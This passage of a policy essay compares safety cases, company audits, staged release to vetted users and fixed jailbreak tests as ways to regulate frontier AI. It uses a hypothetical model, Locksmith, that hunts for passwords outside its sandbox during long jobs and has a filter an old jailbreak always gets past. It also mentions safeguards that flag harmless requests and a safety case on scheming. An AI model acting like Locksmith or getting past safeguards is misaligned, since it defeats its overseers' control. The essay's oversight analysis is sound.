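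Other risks come from combining models. A highly capable agent might lack dangerous knowledge of biology that a much weaker model has. A regulator who tested the two separately could miss the danger of using them together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a drug company can rarely make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A cartridge on a shop shelf is like the pill, but a hosted AI model is more like the bank's product, because the developer can weaken its filters or neglect its monitoring at any time. The fact that a model can become less safe after approval is a serious objection to relying on type approval for AI.

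One proposed rule, meant as an illustration, would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. A threshold based on training compute would probably have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A rule that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. But a spending threshold would miss a company that spent $50 million retraining someone else's published weights to carry out cyberattacks.

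Auditors examine a company's written procedures, access records and test logs, and interview its staff. They report where the company has broken its own rules and, if their instructions allow, where the rules are too weak. Laws that mandate audits often require only a check on whether the company followed its own rules. OpenAI's embedded assessors, who now include Goodfire and Transluce, work under protocols for talking to employees and settling disputes. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest, because an audit depends heavily on the auditor's independence.

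An auditor at Locksmith's developer could find the former contractor in an afternoon by comparing the list of people who can access the weights with the list of current staff. No test of the model would reveal that. But if the company's procedures require only one-hour tests, the auditor could report full compliance without learning about the password searches.

Checking whether a company followed its rules takes fairly little judgement, but deciding whether the rules are good enough takes about as much as reviewing a safety case. For example, an auditor who checked only compliance with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* could say little about most internal use of the company's models.

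### Vetted users first

Anthropic released its Mythos models in stages during 2026. In April it gave about 150 organisations a preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the next stage on 9 June. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 through a programme involving the US government. The public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. Fable 5 sent questions on some risky topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

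By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the latest version, Mythos 5.2, through two verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone else could use Fable 5.2, again the same underlying model with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

The developer judges who the applicant is and what they want to do, then decides which version of the model to provide. This is closer to a British firearms certificate than to a proof mark because it assesses the applicant, so it can deal with deliberate misuse.

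Vetting fails if an approved customer is careless or dishonest. It also doesn't stop people from getting around the safeguards on the public version. Since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a good enough jailbreak of Fable could give anyone some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The government suspended Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak three days after its launch.

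Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. In a million sessions, that could mean nearly 50,000 interruptions. The figure doesn't measure how many of those interruptions stopped an attack or how many attacks got through.

If Locksmith went first to 150 infrastructure companies and security firms, one of them might well notice the model looking for passwords during an overnight job. The others could use it to repair their software before attackers had a similar one. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. Staged release makes use of that period, but the advantage shrinks once a rival publishes a model with the same abilities.

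The developer would discover the security firm's shared account only if it asked applicants how they manage log-ins. Firms with the unfiltered version wouldn't need a jailbreak, so the old jailbreak could remain unfixed until the public launch. The former contractor could still steal the weights.

Someone must also decide when to admit more users. If none of the 150 organisations had a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as one organisation in 50. Security professionals are also an unusual group, so their experience may be of little use in predicting what the general public will do.

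### Locksmith under a fixed test

A public body could instead test Locksmith with 200 published jailbreaks, trying each on 20 harmful requests. Suppose the old jailbreak works all 20 times and the others never work. If the rule is that no jailbreak may succeed more than once, Locksmith fails. The tester needs almost no judgement, because a committee has already chosen the list and the limit.

The wording of the limit matters because Locksmith would pass a rule that required it to refuse 99% of all the requests. Its 20 failures in 4,000 attempts are a rate of 0.5%, but attackers would need only the one jailbreak that always works.

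The fixed test finds the jailbreak more reliably than the other methods do, but misses most of the other problems:

| Problem | Safety case | Company audit | Vetted users first | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old jailbreak | found if the developer's testers tried it | found if auditors see that a required test was skipped | probably missed | found |
| Password searches | found if the reviewer asks about long jobs | found if the company's rules require long tests | probably found | missed, unless the test includes long jobs |
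| Former contractor's access | probably missed | found | missed | missed |
| Security firm's shared account | probably missed | found if auditors examine how the developer vets customers | found if vetting covers log-ins | missed |
| Judgement left to the reviewer | a great deal | little on compliance, much on whether the rules are adequate | much, in choosing users and deciding when to admit more | almost none |

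None of these methods would reliably catch a jailbreak invented after release, so the developer would still need to monitor the model and be able to withdraw it.

### Fixed tests for some properties, argument for the rest

A regulator could combine these methods. It would set fixed tests for properties it can specify, such as resistance to a defined set of jailbreaks and hijacking attempts. The developer would have to address the remaining questions in a safety case, including how much the model could help attackers and whether containment would hold.

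The fixed tests should come first, and no argument should override a failure. Otherwise, a developer with good writers could explain away a jailbreak that works every time. Passing should only entitle the developer to a review of its safety case. Locksmith's developer would repair its filter and repeat the test, perhaps within a week. The reviewer would then ask about long jobs, send auditors to check who can access the weights, and perhaps approve the model only for vetted users at first.

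Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could accommodate a design like this, since it would allow some requirements for models within a wider system for regulating companies. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should fit a particular system and its setting. That is a good reason not to prescribe the whole argument, but a weaker objection to a jailbreak test, since almost any developer selling a powerful model to the public would want to pass one.

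As measurement improves, fixed tests could replace some of the arguments, much as C.I.P. added limits for steel shot. An AI regulator could first ask for an argument about whether a model searches for passwords during long tasks, then switch to a fixed test once several laboratories could get the same result from it.

The main danger is that officials and developers would both concentrate on the test results. Officials can defend a failed test in court more easily than their doubts about an argument, and developers would know that a failed test was more likely to stop them than a weak argument. A regulator would need reviewers who were confident enough to reject a model that had passed every fixed test. The regulator should also have to state in writing which claim it rejected and why.

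### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

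Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what a company already wants to believe. Audits can have the same problem if the auditor checks that a procedure exists but not that anyone follows it.

Early signs of the problem have appeared in AI. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case to show that its models were incapable of scheming, or secretly working against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

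Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers should begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, not because it didn't crash in testing. They criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on release. By their standard, proof houses also test too late. A proof house can wait for the finished gun because an overload reveals most of the dangerous weaknesses in a barrel, but no AI test reveals nearly as much.

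Starting early would keep a developer from writing the safety argument in the last week before a launch. It might not have saved the Nimrod, because the people assessing the aircraft were sure it was safe before they looked. AI developers may be just as sure about their models, and they also lose money by waiting.

A regulator could reduce that temptation by making the developer state, before testing, which results would stop the release. Locksmith's developer might promise not to release the model if it looked for passwords outside its sandbox even once in 500 overnight jobs. If the model did so three times, the developer could not argue that three was too few to matter.
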